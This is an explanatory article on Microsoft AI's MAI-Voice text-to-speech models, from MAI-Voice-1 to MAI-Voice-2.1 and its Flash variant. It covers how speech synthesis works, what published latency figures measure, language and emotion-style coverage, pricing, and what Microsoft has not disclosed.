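# Microsoft's MAI-Voice-2.1 and MAI-Voice-2.1-Flash speech generation models

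## Text-to-speech, voice agents and how their speed is measured

On 1 October 2026 Microsoft AI released MAI-Voice-2.1 and MAI-Voice-2.1-Flash, two models that turn text into speech in 23 languages. Flash is faster and cheaper, but Microsoft recommends MAI-Voice-2.1 where the fidelity of the voice matters more than speed. Microsoft AI also released MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming that day, which turns live speech into text. *Our first streaming transcription model debuts at no. 1 on Artificial Analysis* (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes that model.

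Microsoft AI is the division that builds Microsoft's own models. It began this work in mid-2025, according to its *Introducing MAI-Image-2.5-Pro and MAI-Voice-2-Flash* (2026). Outside developers use and pay for the models through Microsoft Foundry, the company's cloud platform.

### From text to sound

Text-to-speech (TTS) software turns written text into spoken audio. The basic difficulty is that digital audio is a very long list of numbers. At 24 kHz, a common sampling rate for speech, one second of audio takes 24,000 numbers, far too many for a large model to predict one after another at conversational speed.

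Many designers therefore start from a neural audio codec, a network that compresses speech into a short sequence of codes and can rebuild the sound from them. *Is Prosody Encoded in the Neural Audio Codec Mimi?* (2026) explains that the codes carry the speaker's identity and manner of delivery as well as the words. A model can then predict each code from the earlier ones, much as a chatbot's language model predicts the next word. *T5Gemma-TTS Technical Report* (2026) credits the VALL-E model with pioneering this approach. Given a three-second recording, VALL-E could imitate a voice that was not in its training data.

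The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) describes one such model. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then produces speech in steps of 80 milliseconds (ms), or 12.5 steps per second of sound. At each step, the main network predicts one code that mostly carries the content of the speech, and a smaller module adds 15 codes for the acoustic detail, which makes 200 codes per second of speech. A small decoder turns the codes into a waveform, the signal a loudspeaker can play. The decoder needs only the codes produced so far, so it can start on the beginning of a sentence while the main network is still working on the rest.

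Other models add an intermediate stage. IndexTTS-2 predicts its codes one by one, converts them into a mel-spectrogram (a chart of the sound's energy at each frequency over time), and then makes the waveform. Du, Yu and Lai (2026), in *Faster IndexTTS-2*, timed each stage and found that the one-by-one prediction took over 80% of the total time in the original software. Some models avoid this bottleneck by generating the whole utterance in parallel, though Du and colleagues consider sequential models more natural.

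Microsoft has published too little about the design of its models to show whether this description of the field also applies to them. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Voice-2 Model Card* (2026), which covers the predecessor of the October models, lists the inputs (a transcript, a recording of the speaker to imitate and optional annotations) and the output (24 kHz mono audio). Neither it nor Microsoft AI's *MAI-Voice-1 Model Card* (2026) names an architecture. Microsoft's developer documentation adds only that the family is built on "in-house speech foundation models". An outsider therefore cannot tell whether Flash owes its speed to a smaller network, fewer prediction steps or something else. Microsoft does name the architecture of Dragon V2.1, a separate voice model, which is a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

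### Prosody, and what word error rate leaves out

Prosody is the pitch, loudness, rhythm and pauses of speech, which spelling does not specify. The sentence "You moved my appointment" is a statement when spoken with a falling pitch and a question when spoken with a rising pitch. Stressing "my" suggests that someone else's appointment should have been moved. A TTS model has to choose one of these readings from the same text.

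A text-to-speech system can infer how to speak a sentence from the surrounding words. Microsoft says MAI-Voice-1 infers emotion, pace and rhythm this way. A developer can also choose a style. Klaus, a German voice of MAI-Voice-2, has 18 of them, including "regretful", "jealous" and "whispering". Prosody also matters for taking turns in conversation. *Emotional and Interactional Prosody across Animal Communication Systems* notes that a low pitch and a drawn-out last word help to show that a speaker's turn is ending, so a synthetic voice that gets these cues wrong may sound as if it hasn't finished.

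Because one sentence has many acceptable readings, there is no correct recording against which to mark a TTS model. Listeners' judgements are one substitute. Another is word error rate (WER), which comes from the testing of transcription models:

WER = (words wrongly replaced + words dropped + words inserted) ÷ words actually spoken

Suppose a caller says "please move my appointment to Tuesday the ninth of March", which is ten words. A transcript that has "Thursday" instead of "Tuesday" and omits "the" contains two errors, so its WER is 20%. To apply the measure to TTS, researchers run the synthetic speech through a transcription model and compare the result with the original text. Du and colleagues used Whisper as the transcription model and got 1.97% for their fastest full-quality English version. The figure shows that the words were intelligible, though it also includes any mistakes Whisper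 made. It hardly measures prosody, so a flat, bored reading with clear consonants could score perfectly.

### Two ways to build a voice agent

A voice agent is a program that holds a spoken conversation and can act for the caller, for example by looking up an order. One way to build it is as a pipeline of three models. The first transcribes the caller's speech, issuing a partial transcript that it revises as more sound arrives, then a final one after the caller stops. The system also needs end-of-turn detection, which decides whether the caller has finished or is only pausing. A language model then works out the reply, and a TTS model speaks it. This design lets a developer change one part and keep the others. In a Microsoft demonstration called DuoAI, the language model "is modular and can be swapped as needed", according to Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Voice-2*. Faults are also easier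 to locate. Microsoft (2026) describes a slow answer to a billing inquiry, which a developer can trace to speech recognition, the language model, a call to the billing system or speech synthesis. The drawbacks are that the delays of the parts add up and that the language model receives only a transcript, without the caller's tone of voice.

The alternative is a speech-to-speech model, a single model that takes in audio and produces audio. The caller's speech doesn't have to be turned into a written transcript, so hesitation or irritation in the voice can in principle affect the reply. One example is Qwen3-Omni, which has a component called the Thinker and another called the Talker, which generates the speech codes. *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) gives a theoretical delay of 234 ms from audio input to the first piece of spoken output. Some speech-to-speech models are full duplex, meaning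 that they can listen and speak at the same time, as people do when they murmur agreement or interrupt. However, the developer can't choose the transcriber, the language model and the voice separately. Microsoft also offers speech-to-speech models in Foundry.

### What the latency figures measure

Latency simply means delay, and published latency figures for speech models refer to several different delays.

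The narrowest measure of speed is model inference latency, the time the model's own computation takes, excluding the network and the rest of the system. For the October models, Microsoft AI's product page, *MAI Voice 2.1*, lists an inference latency of about 550 ms for MAI-Voice-2.1 and about 45 ms for Flash. The page does not state the hardware, the length of the text, or whether the time is measured to the first sound or the last.

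Time to first audio is the delay between sending text to a TTS model and receiving the first playable sound. Research papers such as *TigerTTS* (2026) often call it first-packet latency. The delay depends on where it is measured, and Microsoft's guide to its speech service separates the delay at the server from the delay at the customer's machine, which includes the network. The network adds a round trip even when a connection is already open, and opening a new one adds several more exchanges beforehand, so Microsoft advises developers to connect while the user is still talking.

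Total generation time runs until the last sound is ready. It grows with the length of the text, while Microsoft says that time to first audio does not. Engineers often divide total generation time by the duration of the audio to get the real-time factor. A value of 0.25 means that four seconds of speech take one second to generate.

A caller experiences none of these directly, only the silence between the end of their own sentence and the start of the reply.

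Speed figures can differ widely even for a single model. Du and colleagues ran their faster version of IndexTTS-2 on 1,088 English samples with one NVIDIA A100 processor. When the model produced each utterance whole, the audio was ready after 875 ms on average. When it streamed the audio in one-second chunks, the first chunk was ready after 406 ms but the last only after 1,497 ms, because each chunk needs its own pass through the later stages. Streaming also slightly reduced quality, lowering an automatic naturalness score from 3.53 to 3.36.

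This example puts that streaming model into a pipeline, with invented but plausible figures for the other steps. The agent waits for 300 ms of silence before treating the caller's turn as finished. The final transcript takes another 100 ms. The language model then takes 400 ms to generate a first sentence of 20 tokens, at 20 ms per token, and the network round trip to the TTS service takes 60 ms.

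| Measure | Clock starts | Clock stops | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model inference latency (to first sound) | TTS model receives the text | First chunk leaves the model | 406 ms |
| Time to first audio | Agent sends the text | First chunk reaches the agent | 466 ms |
| Total generation time | TTS model receives the text | Last chunk leaves the model | 1,497 ms |
| Delay the caller hears | Caller stops speaking | Reply begins | 1,266 ms |

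Without streaming, the caller would wait 1,735 ms, even though the complete recording would be ready sooner.

The language model's share of the delay depends on how much text the TTS model needs before it can begin. *CosyVoice 2* (2024) gives an upper limit on the delay in a voice chat as N × d + T, where N is the number of text tokens needed for the first piece of sound, d is the language model's time per token and T is the TTS model's own time to first audio. In the example, the limit is 20 × 20 ms + 406 ms, or 806 ms. If the TTS model could start after five tokens, the limit would fall to 506 ms. Models such as *FlashTTS* (2026) therefore accept text as it arrives instead of waiting for a full sentence.

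A model that generates speech quickly can still take time to start. The model in *TontaubeV1* (2026) generates speech 12.5 times faster than playback but needs about 200 ms to deliver its first sound. Load also affects this delay. The *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* lists a time to first audio of 97 ms for its smallest model when serving one request and 299 ms when serving six at once. Latency figures from different companies are therefore hard to compare without their test conditions.

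### The human yardstick

The usual reference for how short a silence must be to pass for ordinary conversation is Stivers and colleagues (2009), who timed answers to yes-or-no questions in video recordings of natural conversation in ten languages. On average, the answer began 208 ms after the question ended, according to the summary in *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*. Japanese speakers were the quickest, averaging 7 ms, and Danish speakers the slowest, averaging 469 ms. Averages can be close to zero because researchers count an overlap as a negative gap, as *The effects of processing and sequence organization* explains.

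Later work found a wider range of gaps. A study of 24 languages by Dingemanse and Liesenfeld, cited in *Human turn-taking development*, found an average of only 59 ms. *Expanded transition spaces* reports an average of 750 ms across 62 question-answer pairs in Garrwa, an Aboriginal language of northern Australia. So 200 ms is a fair central figure, with real variation around it. These studies timed people talking to people, and callers may well allow a machine more time.

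Gaps this short are puzzling because a person needs 600 ms or more to prepare even a single word. Levinson and Torreira (2015), in *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language*, conclude that people predict how the other speaker's turn will end and start planning their answer before it does. They also review evidence that after about 600 ms of silence, listeners start to suspect an unwelcome answer. In one telephone call, the caller asked whether someone would be in the office on Monday and, after two seconds of silence, answered "Probably not" himself.

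The agent in the example takes 1,266 ms, more than twice that threshold. Even with a TTS model that took no time, it would take 860 ms, which is still above the threshold. Overlapping the stages, as people do, saves more time. *微软上新三款语音AI模型*, a Chinese news report by 李 on the October release, describes how a live transcription model lets a voice assistant start reasoning and prepare its tool calls from the partial transcript while the user is still speaking.

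## August 2025 to July 2026: MAI-Voice-1, MAI-Voice-2 and the first Flash model

Microsoft AI's first speech model, MAI-Voice-1, supported only English, and the company promoted it for its speed. Within eleven months Microsoft was offering developers two newer models, MAI-Voice-2 for expressive speech and MAI-Voice-2-Flash for quick replies.

### MAI-Voice-1

Microsoft AI announced MAI-Voice-1 on 28 August 2025. Two features of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, already used the model. Copilot Daily reads out updates such as the weather forecast, and Podcasts turns text into a podcast. Anyone could also try the model in Copilot Labs, where Microsoft suggested using it to create interactive stories and guided meditations.

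Microsoft AI's *Two in-house models in support of our mission* claims that MAI-Voice-1 can generate a minute of audio in under a second on a single GPU, a real-time factor below 0.017. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft debut new voice models* (2025) notes that Microsoft did not say which GPU it used. GPUs vary widely in speed, so the figure is hard to compare with those for other models. OpenAI released its own voice model, gpt-realtime, on the same day as MAI-Voice-1. Developers could use gpt-realtime immediately, but Microsoft offered MAI-Voice-1 only in Copilot.

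Outside developers got access to MAI-Voice-1 through Microsoft Foundry on 2 April 2026. *Announcing 3 new world class MAI models, available in Foundry* (Suleyman, 2026) gives a starting price of $22 per million characters of text. *Introducing MAI-Transcribe-1, MAI-Voice-1, and MAI-Image-2 in Microsoft Foundry* (Moneypenny, 2026) repeats the speed claim, again without naming the GPU. The release was a public preview, which Microsoft provides without a service-level guarantee and advises against using in production.

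Developers could choose from six prebuilt US English voices: Jasper, June, Grant, Iris, Reed and Joy. Microsoft recommends, for example, June for customer service and Iris for narration. With Microsoft's approval, developers could also create a custom voice from a short recording.

In the model card for MAI-Voice-1, Microsoft AI lists audiobooks, games, lectures, automated phone systems, and assistants in cars and household appliances as intended uses. It had not yet divided these uses between separate models. The card excludes only uses that break Microsoft's code of conduct.

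### Why high throughput does not mean a quick first sound

A minute of audio per second is a measure of throughput, the amount of speech a system produces in a given time. Throughput matters for a podcast, because the whole file can be generated before anyone listens. A caller waiting for an answer notices the time to first audio instead. Microsoft did not publish that figure for MAI-Voice-1, either when it announced the model or when it opened it to developers.

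The two can diverge because some models output no sound until they have processed the whole utterance. *An Ultra-Low Latency, End-to-End Streaming Speech Synthesis Architecture via Block-Wise Generation* (2026) describes conventional systems that must compute the spectrogram of an entire utterance before the last stage, the vocoder, can begin making the waveform. Suppose, using invented figures, that such a model needs 300 ms for any request plus 10 ms for each second of speech. A minute of audio then takes 900 ms, which would satisfy Microsoft's claim. A three-second reply takes 330 ms, during which the caller hears nothing. The model generates the minute of audio 67 times faster than playback, but the short reply only 9 times faster.

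Throughput also depends on how many requests the GPU handles together. Microsoft did not say whether its minute of audio was one long recording or, say, twelve five-second clips made at once. Cai, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of simultaneous requests on their own small speech model in *Unifying Speech Recognition, Synthesis and Conversion with Autoregressive Transformers*. With one request, the first chunk of sound arrived after 259 ms and the real-time factor was 0.197, so the system produced about 5 seconds of speech per second. With ten requests at once, the average real-time factor rose only to 0.282, so the ten streams together produced about 35 seconds of speech per second, seven times as much. But the average wait for the first chunk more than doubled, to 545 ms.

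Engineers can reduce this conflict. In *VoxServe*, Kamahori, Kadekodi and colleagues (2026) studied models such as Qwen3-TTS, running its decoder on 0.8-second chunks. Running the decoder on a small part of the GPU, alongside the main network, raised total output but increased the decoding time for a batch of 16 chunks from 10 ms to 49 ms. For most chunks, this delay need not interrupt the speech, because the listener is still hearing earlier ones, but delaying the first chunk makes the speech start later.

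Their system therefore gives the whole GPU to first chunks and to any later chunk that is about to be needed, and processes the rest in batches. On one NVIDIA H100, it handled 48 requests per second while at least 90% of them started within 200 ms and played without a stall, compared with 32 for the best existing system. High throughput and a quick start are compatible, but the quick start takes separate engineering, and Microsoft's claim about MAI-Voice-1 does not show whether the model had that engineering.

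### MAI-Voice-2

Microsoft released MAI-Voice-2 on 2 June 2026 at Build, its developer conference. The price stayed at $22 per million characters, and the number of languages rose from one to 15. These languages cover 18 locales because English, Spanish and Portuguese each come in two national varieties. Microsoft's *MAI-Voice-2* (2026), the model's entry in the Foundry catalogue, also mentions Japanese, but the launch post does not, and Microsoft's June documentation lists no Japanese voice.

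The new model gives developers more control over emotion by letting them set the strength of a chosen style with a number. The available styles depend heavily on the voice. Of the 46 prebuilt voices that Microsoft listed in June, 12 had no styles, including every Hungarian and Romanian voice. The Russian, Thai and Turkish voices had the same 13 styles, which included "nostalgic" and "caring" but not the "whispering" and "angry" styles that most of the German, French and Italian voices had.

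MAI-Voice-2 can also change language in the middle of a sentence. Microsoft names two pairs, Hindi–English and Spanish–English. One of its Spanish–English samples contains the words "staples of Mexican cuisine, pero también incluyen ingredients like cilantro". The model has to pronounce each part as a speaker of that language would while still sounding like one person. Microsoft AI reports that the model did this fluidly in internal testing but gives no figures.

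In 2,500 listening tests, listeners preferred MAI-Voice-2 to MAI-Voice-1 by 72.1% to 27.9%. If the tests were independent of one another, the margin of error would be about two percentage points, so the preference is clear. It is harder to judge how far the result generalises, because Microsoft AI does not describe the listeners, voices or sentences. It calls the tests "side-by-side" but does not say whether listeners knew which model they were hearing. MAI-Voice-1 spoke only English, so the result presumably applies only to English, not to the 14 added languages.

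A second test compared MAI-Voice-2 with recordings of real people in 11 languages. Listeners preferred the model in 45.5% of 2,222 responses and the human recording in 44%, and 10.5% were ties. The difference of about 33 responses is well within what chance could produce, so the test found no overall preference. Microsoft published only the average across languages. If the responses were evenly spread, each language had only about 200, so the model could easily have done noticeably worse in one language without the average showing it.

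Microsoft also states that the model's speech is "indistinguishable from recordings of the same voice" in evaluations of speaker similarity. Speaker similarity measures only whether two recordings seem to come from the same person, so a synthetic voice can closely resemble the original and still deliver a sentence oddly.

### Latency-critical uses fall out of scope

The launch post for MAI-Voice-2 gives no speed figure, although speed had been the main selling point of MAI-Voice-1. Microsoft AI explained the omission in the model card, writing under out-of-scope uses that the model "prioritizes naturalness and expressivity over latency-critical scenarios". Microsoft was acknowledging that the model was a poor fit for some uses, particularly conversations that need fast answers. The card for MAI-Voice-1 had no such entry.

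The boundary was unclear, because the same card recommends MAI-Voice-2 for chatbots, virtual assistants and call-centre phone systems, all of which may have a person waiting for a reply. The catalogue entry is milder and excludes only "ultra-low latency scenarios". Some phone systems mostly play fixed messages, which a company can generate in advance, so a slow model would do no harm there. For live conversation, developers needed to know how long the model took to start speaking, but Microsoft gave no figure.

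Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026), the transcript of that day's keynote, mentions a second model, Voice-2-Flash, and describes it as offering the best value and speed for "ultra latency-sensitive Voice Agents". The keynote described voice agents as "the big thing in 2026". Flash became available to developers seven weeks later.

Microsoft's own set of models for a voice agent was also incomplete because its newest transcription model, MAI-Transcribe-1.5, worked mainly on finished recordings. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Transcribe-1.5* lists live transcription for voice agents among the features still to come.

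### MAI-Voice-2-Flash

MAI-Voice-2-Flash entered public preview on 23 July 2026. Microsoft AI justified having two models by saying that one was for a creative studio that wants the highest fidelity, while Flash was for a customer service centre that handles millions of calls a day.

MAI-Voice-2-Flash supports the same 15 languages and 18 locales as MAI-Voice-2 and keeps the control over emotion. Microsoft's catalogue entry, *MAI-Voice-2-Flash* (2026), adds call-centre agents to the recommended uses and drops entertainment, marketing and self-authored content. The entry also omits long-form narration and speech with several speakers, which Microsoft lists as capabilities of MAI-Voice-2.

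Microsoft says Flash is twice as fast as MAI-Voice-2, but does not specify whether it starts speaking in half the time or produces twice as much audio per second. Only a faster start would directly shorten a caller's wait. Microsoft had given no latency for MAI-Voice-2, so developers could not convert the ratio into milliseconds. The company also says Flash retains the larger model's natural prosody and acoustic quality, but it published no listening test with the launch.

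Flash costs $15 per million characters, 32% less than MAI-Voice-2. If a minute of English speech takes about 900 characters, Flash costs roughly 1.4 cents a minute and MAI-Voice-2 roughly 2 cents. A call centre whose agents speak for a million minutes a month would pay about $13,500 instead of $19,800.

By 23 July, Flash was powering Dynamics 365 Contact Center, Microsoft's cloud system for customer service, which works with a company's existing customer records. In June, Microsoft had said it was integrating MAI-Voice-2 into the product. It did not explain the change, though the switch is consistent with the model card's warning about latency. Microsoft AI says that T-Mobile and EasyJet use the system, but not whether their callers hear Flash. Microsoft also added Flash to Azure Voice Live, its service for building voice agents.

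Microsoft says Flash reduces GPU costs in the contact centre by up to 89%, which would leave about a ninth of the original cost. That figure is a best case, and Microsoft doesn't name the baseline. It does name one in the same announcement for its image model in PowerPoint, where it claims an 84% saving over OpenAI's GPT-Image-2. If the baseline for Flash were MAI-Voice-2, doubling the speed would explain a saving of only about half, and the rest would have to come from something else, such as handling more calls on each GPU. The baseline may equally be another company's model. In either case, the saving is in Microsoft's own costs, and customers see only the list price.

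Flash is a short-lived product. Its listing on OpenRouter, a site that resells access to AI models, gives 31 December 2026 as the model's retirement date (*MAI-Voice-2-Flash*, 2026).

| Model | Date | Languages | Price per million characters | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-Voice-1 | Announced 28 August 2025; open to developers 2 April 2026 | English | $22 | General: narration, entertainment, assistants, phone systems |
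| MAI-Voice-2 | 2 June 2026 | 15 (18 locales) | $22 | Expressive and long-form speech; assistants where latency is not critical |
| MAI-Voice-2-Flash | 23 July 2026 | 15 (18 locales) | $15 | Voice agents, call centres and other live conversation |

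## October 2026: MAI-Voice-2.1 and its 23 languages

Microsoft released MAI-Voice-2.1 on 1 October 2026, four months after MAI-Voice-2 and ten weeks after the first Flash model. It costs $22 per million characters, the same as MAI-Voice-2.

The main news was the transcription model, not the voice models. Microsoft AI took the title of its launch post from the transcription model's first place in an outside ranking, and 李 treated that model as the core of the release. The next day, heise online's *Microsoft erweitert KI-Modellfamilie MAI um drei Audio-Modelle* (2026) presented all three models to German readers as audio functions for voice agents. That description suits MAI-Voice-2.1 less well than the other two. Microsoft AI demonstrated it with a football commentary, a guided meditation, a pirate's speech and a coffee order in mock-Shakespearean English, all performances in which a listener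 is unlikely to mind a short wait at the start.

### Languages and locales

MAI-Voice-2.1 supports Chinese, Czech, Danish, Dutch, English, Finnish, French, German, Hindi, Hungarian, Indonesian, Italian, Korean, Norwegian, Polish, Portuguese, Romanian, Russian, Spanish, Swedish, Thai, Turkish and Vietnamese. Microsoft AI's product page names 20 of these and has audio samples in the other three: Chinese, Italian and Korean.

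Eight of the languages are new since MAI-Voice-2: Czech, Danish, Finnish, Indonesian, Norwegian, Polish, Swedish and Vietnamese. Some of them use pitch to tell words apart. In Vietnamese, the syllable "ma" can mean a ghost, a mother or a rice seedling, depending on its tone. The Swedish word "anden" means "the duck" with one pitch pattern and "the spirit" with another. A speech model that raises its pitch to sound excited must therefore avoid changing one word into another. Microsoft AI had some experience with this problem, since MAI-Voice-2 already covered two tone languages, Chinese and Thai.

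李 gives the number of locales as 26, up from 18 for MAI-Voice-2. That total fits if each new language has one locale and the older languages have gained none. English would then still be available only in US and Australian forms, Spanish only in those of Spain and Mexico, and Portuguese only in those of Brazil and Portugal. A British bank or an Indian airline would have no English voice with a local accent. This breakdown is an inference from the totals.

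Several of the world's largest languages are missing, including Arabic, Bengali, Japanese and Urdu. Microsoft seems to have planned to support Arabic and Japanese, since *MAI-Voice-2-Preview*, an early sample notebook for developers, lists them and Indonesian among the languages of MAI-Voice-2. None of the three was in the June release, and only Indonesian was added in October. The transcription model released on the same day as MAI-Voice-2.1 handles 60 languages, so a voice agent that uses both models can transcribe many languages that it cannot speak.

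### One voice in several languages

Microsoft claims that a voice in MAI-Voice-2.1 keeps its identity when it changes language and takes on a natural local accent in each. According to 李, an assistant could answer in English, Chinese or German without the developer setting up a separate voice for each. Microsoft AI promotes the feature with the slogan "Same voice. A world of languages." and demonstrates it with Harper, a voice that MAI-Voice-2 offered for US English.

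A speaker's identity and accent are hard to separate because a recording mixes them without marking which features belong to which. Pitch range and the timbre produced by the size and shape of the throat and mouth come from the person, while vowel quality, the pronunciation of "r" and sentence rhythm come from the accent. If a model has only American English recordings of a speaker, the American "r" is as constant in them as the speaker's timbre. The codes that many speech models use do not solve this by themselves, because they carry identity and delivery together.

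A model that copies too much from the recording will therefore make Harper speak German with an American accent, while one that copies too little will produce native German that sounds like someone else. One remedy is to train the model on many speakers of each language, with the speaker and the language as separate inputs, so that it can learn which features change with the person and which with the language. Recordings of people who speak two languages natively are especially useful for this, but they are scarcer. Microsoft has not said which method it uses.

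A convincing test would ask listeners whether the German Harper and the English Harper are the same person, and ask native speakers of German to rate the accent in the same clips. Both judgements are needed because a strongly accented voice could pass the first and any good German voice could pass the second. Microsoft AI reports neither result for MAI-Voice-2.1. In June it claimed that MAI-Voice-2 was indistinguishable from recordings of the same voice, but it did not say that the comparison crossed languages. There may also be no recording of how the German Harper should sound, since one could exist only if the person behind the voice is a native speaker of German.

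Microsoft named the prebuilt voices of MAI-Voice-2 by locale, for example en-US-Harper, de-DE-Klaus and es-MX-Valeria. An airline using prebuilt voices in those three markets would have had a different one in each. If the new feature works as described, the airline could use one recognisable voice in all three, and a caller who changes from English to Spanish halfway through a call would keep hearing it. The airline would still have to test every language separately.

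Microsoft had already promoted MAI-Voice-2 as a way to carry a single voice persona across markets, and developers with permission to copy a voice from a recording could use the copy in all 15 of the model's languages. With MAI-Voice-2.1, Microsoft added eight languages and emphasized a native accent.

### Emotion control

MAI-Voice-2.1 chooses a tone from the text, as its predecessors do, and a developer can override the choice. In Microsoft's speech service, developers do this with Speech Synthesis Markup Language (SSML), a standard way of putting instructions in tags around the words. The example below follows Microsoft's documentation for MAI-Voice-2, leaving out the outer tag that declares the language and the version of the markup:

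```xml
<voice name="en-US-Harper:MAI-Voice-2">
  Your flight to Oslo has changed.
  <mstts:express-as style="regretful" styledegree="1.2">
    I'm sorry about the short notice.
  </mstts:express-as>
</voice>
```

The first line selects the voice and the model. Harper reads the first sentence in whatever tone the model infers, then the second in the "regretful" style. The number sets the strength of the style. The normal value is 1, so 1.2 makes the regret slightly stronger. The model does not speak the tags. According to Microsoft AI, the control in MAI-Voice-2 applies to a sentence or a whole turn rather than a single word.

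Developers have to check where they get style names, because Microsoft's example uses "happiness" but its table of voices lists only "happy".

That table also shows how uneven the control was across languages in June:

| Language | Prebuilt MAI-Voice-2 voices | Styles per voice |
|---|---|---|
| French, German, Italian | 2 each | 18 |
| Chinese | 3 | 10 or 18 |
| Hindi | 4 | 13 or 18 |
| Spanish | 3 | 13 (Spain) or 18 (Mexico) |
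| Portuguese | 5 | 12, 13 or 18 |
| English | 7 | 0, 14 or 18 |
| Korean | 2 | 11 or 13 |
| Russian, Thai, Turkish | 2 each | 13 |
| Dutch | 2 | 0 or 13 |
| Hungarian, Romanian | 4 each | 0 |

Only "excited" and "sad" were available in all 34 voices that had any styles, so a company could not have used a single style name to make its assistant sound apologetic in every market.

MAI-Voice-2.1 may have fixed this. Microsoft AI promises "emotionally rich speech in 23 languages, without sacrificing quality", but its product page doesn't list each voice's styles. The page's samples are a whispering Chinese voice, an angry Italian one and a joyful Korean one. MAI-Voice-2 already had each of these styles in the same language, so the samples are little evidence of which styles work in Danish or Vietnamese, or in Hungarian and Romanian, which had none in June. It is also unclear whether a voice such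 as Harper keeps all its styles when it speaks another language.

There is just as little evidence that the voices are equally good in every language. Microsoft AI published only overall figures from its October listening tests. OpenRouter, a reseller, ranked speech models on a shared set of short prompts, and its listing *Microsoft AI* gives the results for the older MAI-Voice-2. That model tied for first of 36 on a plain English sentence and on one that moved from English into Spanish, but came 15th on a sentence entirely in Spanish. It tied for first when the text contained cues such as "[whispering]", but only for 20th of 35 when the text called for a sigh and a laugh. Each rank rests on a single prompt, and the listing does not explain the scoring, so these results are only weak evidence.

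### Long recordings and audio format

Microsoft AI also promotes MAI-Voice-2.1 for long recordings, saying its speech "holds up across long generations". A model that predicts each piece of sound from the earlier ones can drift, because a small change in pitch or pace becomes part of the context for everything that follows. Splitting a book into short sections limits the drift, but each section may then begin in a slightly different mood. Both faults may be easier to notice over a whole chapter than in a phone call.

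A recording of a 450,000-character novel would cost about $10 to generate and, at 900 characters a minute, would last more than eight hours. But Microsoft AI doesn't state a maximum length or provide any measurement of how stable the voice remains. The longest passage on its product page, Harper's account of a drop of water, is about 200 words long and lasts just over a minute. Visitors can enter up to 800 characters of their own text, which is just under a minute of speech.

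MAI-Voice-2 could also generate several voices in one recording, for example for a dialogue or a dramatised book. The product page for MAI-Voice-2.1 does not mention this ability.

The page doesn't give an audio format either. MAI-Voice-2 produces 24 kHz mono sound, and Microsoft's sample code saves it as an MP3 file at 160 kilobits per second, or 1.2 megabytes a minute. Sound sampled at 24 kHz can contain frequencies up to 12 kHz. A traditional phone line carries only those below about 4 kHz, so callers miss much of the fine detail that distinguishes an expensive voice, though podcasts and phone apps preserve it.

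### Availability and what Microsoft has not disclosed

Developers can use MAI-Voice-2.1 through Microsoft Foundry, and by early December OpenRouter also listed it. OpenRouter may not offer everything Microsoft does. Its listing for MAI-Voice-2 had 4 voices, while Microsoft's June table had 46. OpenRouter passed every MAI-Voice-2 request on to Microsoft's cloud, and its listing gives a typical delay of 1.06 seconds before playback can start. Microsoft had not supplied a figure for this delay.

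Microsoft AI doesn't state on the product page whether MAI-Voice-2.1 is a preview or a finished product. In June, Microsoft described the whole MAI-Voice family as in public preview. Unless that has changed, a company that uses the new model on its customer phone line does so at its own risk. An unofficial copy of the OpenRouter listing gives 31 December 2026 as the date when requests to the older model, MAI-Voice-2, stop. If that date is right, developers had three months from the October release to move to another model.

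Server location also matters to some customers because it affects speed and because rules may limit where their data can go. Microsoft ran MAI-Voice-2 in the eastern United States, central Sweden and Southeast Asia. If MAI-Voice-2.1 uses the same locations, the home countries of all eight new languages are fairly close to a server, but callers in Brazil or Australia are not.

Microsoft AI's model card for MAI-Voice-2 omits the model's size, training data and architecture, and the product page for MAI-Voice-2.1 does not provide these details either. Microsoft may have trained the existing network on eight more languages or built a new one. Listeners in the company's own test preferred the new model to MAI-Voice-2 by 58.9% to 41.1%, so the added languages are probably not the only difference.

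Of the missing details, the training data would be the most useful to a customer. The number of hours of speech in each language would suggest whether to expect the same quality in Finnish as in English, and the number of speakers would suggest how much the model could have learned about separating a voice from its accent. The source of the recordings matters too. Microsoft states that it holds full licensing rights for commercial use of the prebuilt MAI-Voice-2 voices that developers can choose from, but this does not establish whose speech it used to train the model.

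## October 2026: how MAI-Voice-2.1-Flash differs

MAI-Voice-2.1-Flash covers the same 23 languages as MAI-Voice-2.1 and costs about a third less. By Microsoft's figures, it also has about a twelfth of the latency. Both models offer emotion control and voice prompting, which makes a model speak in a particular person's voice from a short recording. Microsoft AI gives these figures on its product page:

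| | MAI-Voice-2.1-Flash | MAI-Voice-2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Model inference latency | About 45 ms | About 550 ms |
| Price per million characters | $15 | $22 |
| Languages | 23 | 23 |
| Emotion control | Yes | Yes |
| Voice prompting | Yes | Yes |
| Recommended use | Where latency matters | Where fidelity matters more than speed |

The models may differ even where their rows match. 李 gives 26 locales for MAI-Voice-2.1 but no number for Flash, and a "yes" for emotion control doesn't show that a voice has the same styles in both models.

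Microsoft AI demonstrates Flash with a single customer-support sample. The text beside it seems to be instructions for producing the demonstration. It suggests showing a caller talking over the agent, but only "if supported", so it is unclear from the page how Flash handles interruptions. In a pipeline, the surrounding software would normally detect the interruption and stop the audio.

### What the 45 ms and 550 ms measure

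Microsoft AI doesn't state its test conditions, or whether the two figures measure the time to the first sound or the last. The label "model inference latency" is ambiguous because the company uses it in two senses elsewhere. *MAI Transcribe 2*, the product page for its transcription models, gives a latency of 10 seconds for an hour of recorded audio, which is the time to transcribe the whole file. For live transcription, it gives a latency of about 128 ms, which can only be the delay before some text appears.

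Flash's 45 ms figure is more naturally read as the time to the first sound, since saving milliseconds matters mainly to someone waiting for a voice to start. It could also be the time to generate a whole utterance. At the rate Microsoft claimed for MAI-Voice-1, a minute of audio per second, a model would generate 2.7 seconds of speech in 45 ms, enough for a short sentence, and 33 seconds in 550 ms. If the 550 ms figure for MAI-Voice-2.1 covers a complete passage and the model can stream, its first sound may arrive well before then.

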